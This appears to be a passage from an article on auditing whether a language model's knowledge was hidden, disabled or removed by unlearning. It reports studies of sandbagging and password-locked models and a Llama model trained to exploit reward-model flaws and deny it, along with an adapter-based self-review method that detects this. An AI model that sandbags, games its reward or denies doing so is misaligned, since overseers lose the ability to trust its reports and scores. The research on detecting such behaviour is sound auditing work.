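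Other internal tests compare forgotten subjects with subjects a model cannot know. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's activations for a question and subtracts its activations for the same question with the subject's identity removed. Across many questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it does not. In all ten models tested, the differences were more consistent for Harry Potter than for invented authors.

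Invented subjects are a practical substitute because training a large model without one real subject is usually too expensive. The substitute is imperfect, since Harry Potter and an invented author differ in more than whether the model knows them. Also, whether greater scatter after unlearning went with easier or harder recovery of the knowledge depended on the recovery method, so an auditor cannot tell from scatter alone whether knowledge is disabled.

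### Tasks that need the fact indirectly

The auditor can check whether the Canberra model uses a fact it doesn't state by asking it whether Australia's capital is on the coast, or by having it plan a visit to the capital's main museums. Sydney is on the coast and Canberra is inland, and the two cities have different museums, so either answer shows which city the model is using.

The auditor needs two comparisons, like those Cywiński and colleagues made for their secret-keeping models. The first is with a model that lacks the fact, to measure how often the task succeeds by luck or through other knowledge. The second is with a model that has the fact in its prompt, to check whether it can do the task. If the audited model does about as well as the model given the fact, it is using the knowledge, so the knowledge is hidden. If it does no better than the model that lacks the fact, the auditor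 can rule out that it used the fact in those tasks, but the fact may still be in its weights.

If the model consistently places the capital on the coast, plans trips to Sydney's museums and recognises "Sydney" most strongly when tested, its belief has probably changed, as happens after training on synthetic documents. The old fact may survive alongside the new belief, and only retraining is likely to reveal it.

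### Training the model to review itself

Some training draws out knowledge a model already has. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a small set of weights, a LoRA adapter, that stays off while the model writes its normal reply. They then turn the adapter on and insert a message telling the model to review what it has just done. With the adapter on, the model acts as an "honest persona" that can draw on the activations behind the reply, and it ends its review with a pass or fail.

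To create training examples, the researchers gave a model the same task with a neutral instruction and with one that encouraged a fault, such as flattering the user. Another model, which could see both instructions, wrote the reviews, so the labels contained information that someone reading only the reply would lack. Christiano and colleagues similarly proposed letting the person who tampered with the vault label the scene.

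The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. For example, the Llama model mentioned countries' populations where they were irrelevant because it had learned that the reward model gave such answers higher scores.

| Reviewer | Exploiting replies detected | Clean replies passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
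| Ordinary Llama, reading the replies | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

A version whose training examples excluded reward exploitation and related subjects also averaged 96.0%. The ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, so some of the adapter's advantage may come from practice at reviewing. But the reviews often named the invented flaws. None of the adapter's training examples contained those flaws, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned earlier.

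Dietz and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from clues in the text by attaching the wrong instructions to the replies. This lowered a Gemma model's accuracy by 9.2 points when its adapter had been trained on Gemma's own replies, and by 4.5 points when it had been trained on replies from Qwen, about which Gemma has no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, which suggests that self-knowledge and clues in the text mattered about equally. The estimate is rough because the two sets of replies also differed in other ways.

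Across nine kinds of fault in a Qwen model, the method was 90.6% accurate on subjects left out of training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. It was poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the persona with nothing to report.

The method is still untested on the Canberra problem, because these tests concerned concealed behaviour rather than suppressed facts. If an adapter trained on other subjects made the model answer "Canberra", the fact would have survived. Because the adapter changes the model's weights, the fact would count as disabled rather than hidden, unless a prompt alone could also produce it.

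### Retraining and the model that never knew

Light retraining is the strongest test, but its results need careful interpretation because recovery depends on the task and the training method. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good demonstration often restored most of a password-locked model's ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Restoring performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When they could only reward correct answers, without demonstrations, recovery was less reliable because there is little to reward if a model almost never answers correctly.

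Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of both sandbagging models by training them on a single correct demonstration of each task. The same training improved some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science test. It raised one sandbagger's score on a computer-security task by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Improvement after retraining can therefore come partly from new learning or from better use of an ability that was not hidden. Training on other tasks was not a safe alternative, because it failed to expose a model that sandbagged on only one task.

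To test facts, an auditor can retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did. If the model recovers the facts left out of the retraining, the knowledge was disabled. If it does not, the auditor should also retrain it on those facts and compare how quickly it learns them with how quickly a model that never knew them does.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) shows how much faster models can relearn a skill than learn it for the first time. Researchers tried to remove a skill from small chess models in several ways, then compared them with models that had never learned it, starting from the same level of performance. The models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it. The ratio was 4 to 11 for a rule of chemical notation, but only 0.8 to 2.7 for grammatical agreement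 in ordinary text. The low ratio for grammatical agreement does not show that it was removed, because the models still performed better at it after the removal attempts than a model that had never learned it.

Slow relearning can also mislead, because the knowledge may be strongly suppressed rather than gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that omitted some of its rules. At most levels of the grammar, the networks at first relearned the missing rules much faster than new networks learned them. This advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can eventually remove knowledge that it at first only disabled. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned networks were slower than new ones from the start, because retraining first had to undo the suppression.

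A developer can reduce this uncertainty by training small models without the facts and comparing them with small models that learned the facts and then underwent the same unlearning method. For a large model, the auditor may have only invented facts for comparison, and those might be harder or easier to learn than the real ones. In that case, the auditor often cannot tell whether the knowledge was hidden, disabled or removed.

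### From results to verdicts

The table assumes that the auditor has tested many facts and that retraining on some of them doesn't make the others easier to guess.

| Result | Verdict | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The base model could not answer reliably | Cannot tell | Whether there was anything to remove |
| A prompt that does not supply the fact brings it out | Hidden | How easily other users could find such a prompt |
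| Direct questions fail, but the model uses the fact in indirect tasks | Hidden | Whether a prompt would make the model state it |
| Accuracy is well below chance on questions the training did not cover | Not removed | Whether a prompt would bring out the correct answers |
| Prompts fail, but recognition is well above the level for unknown questions | Not removed | Whether the knowledge is hidden or disabled |
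| Answers, indirect tasks and recognition all favour the same false answer | Belief probably replaced | Whether the old fact survives in the weights |
| Prompts and readouts fail, and nobody has retrained the model | Cannot tell | Whether the knowledge is disabled, removed or hidden from these tests |
| Prompts fail, but untrained facts return after retraining on others | Disabled | Whether an untried prompt would also work |
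| Untrained facts do not return, and there is no suitable comparison model | Cannot tell | Whether the knowledge is disabled or removed |
| Every test fails, and the model relearns the facts no faster than one that never had them | Removed, as far as these tests can show | Whether strong suppression is slowing the relearning |
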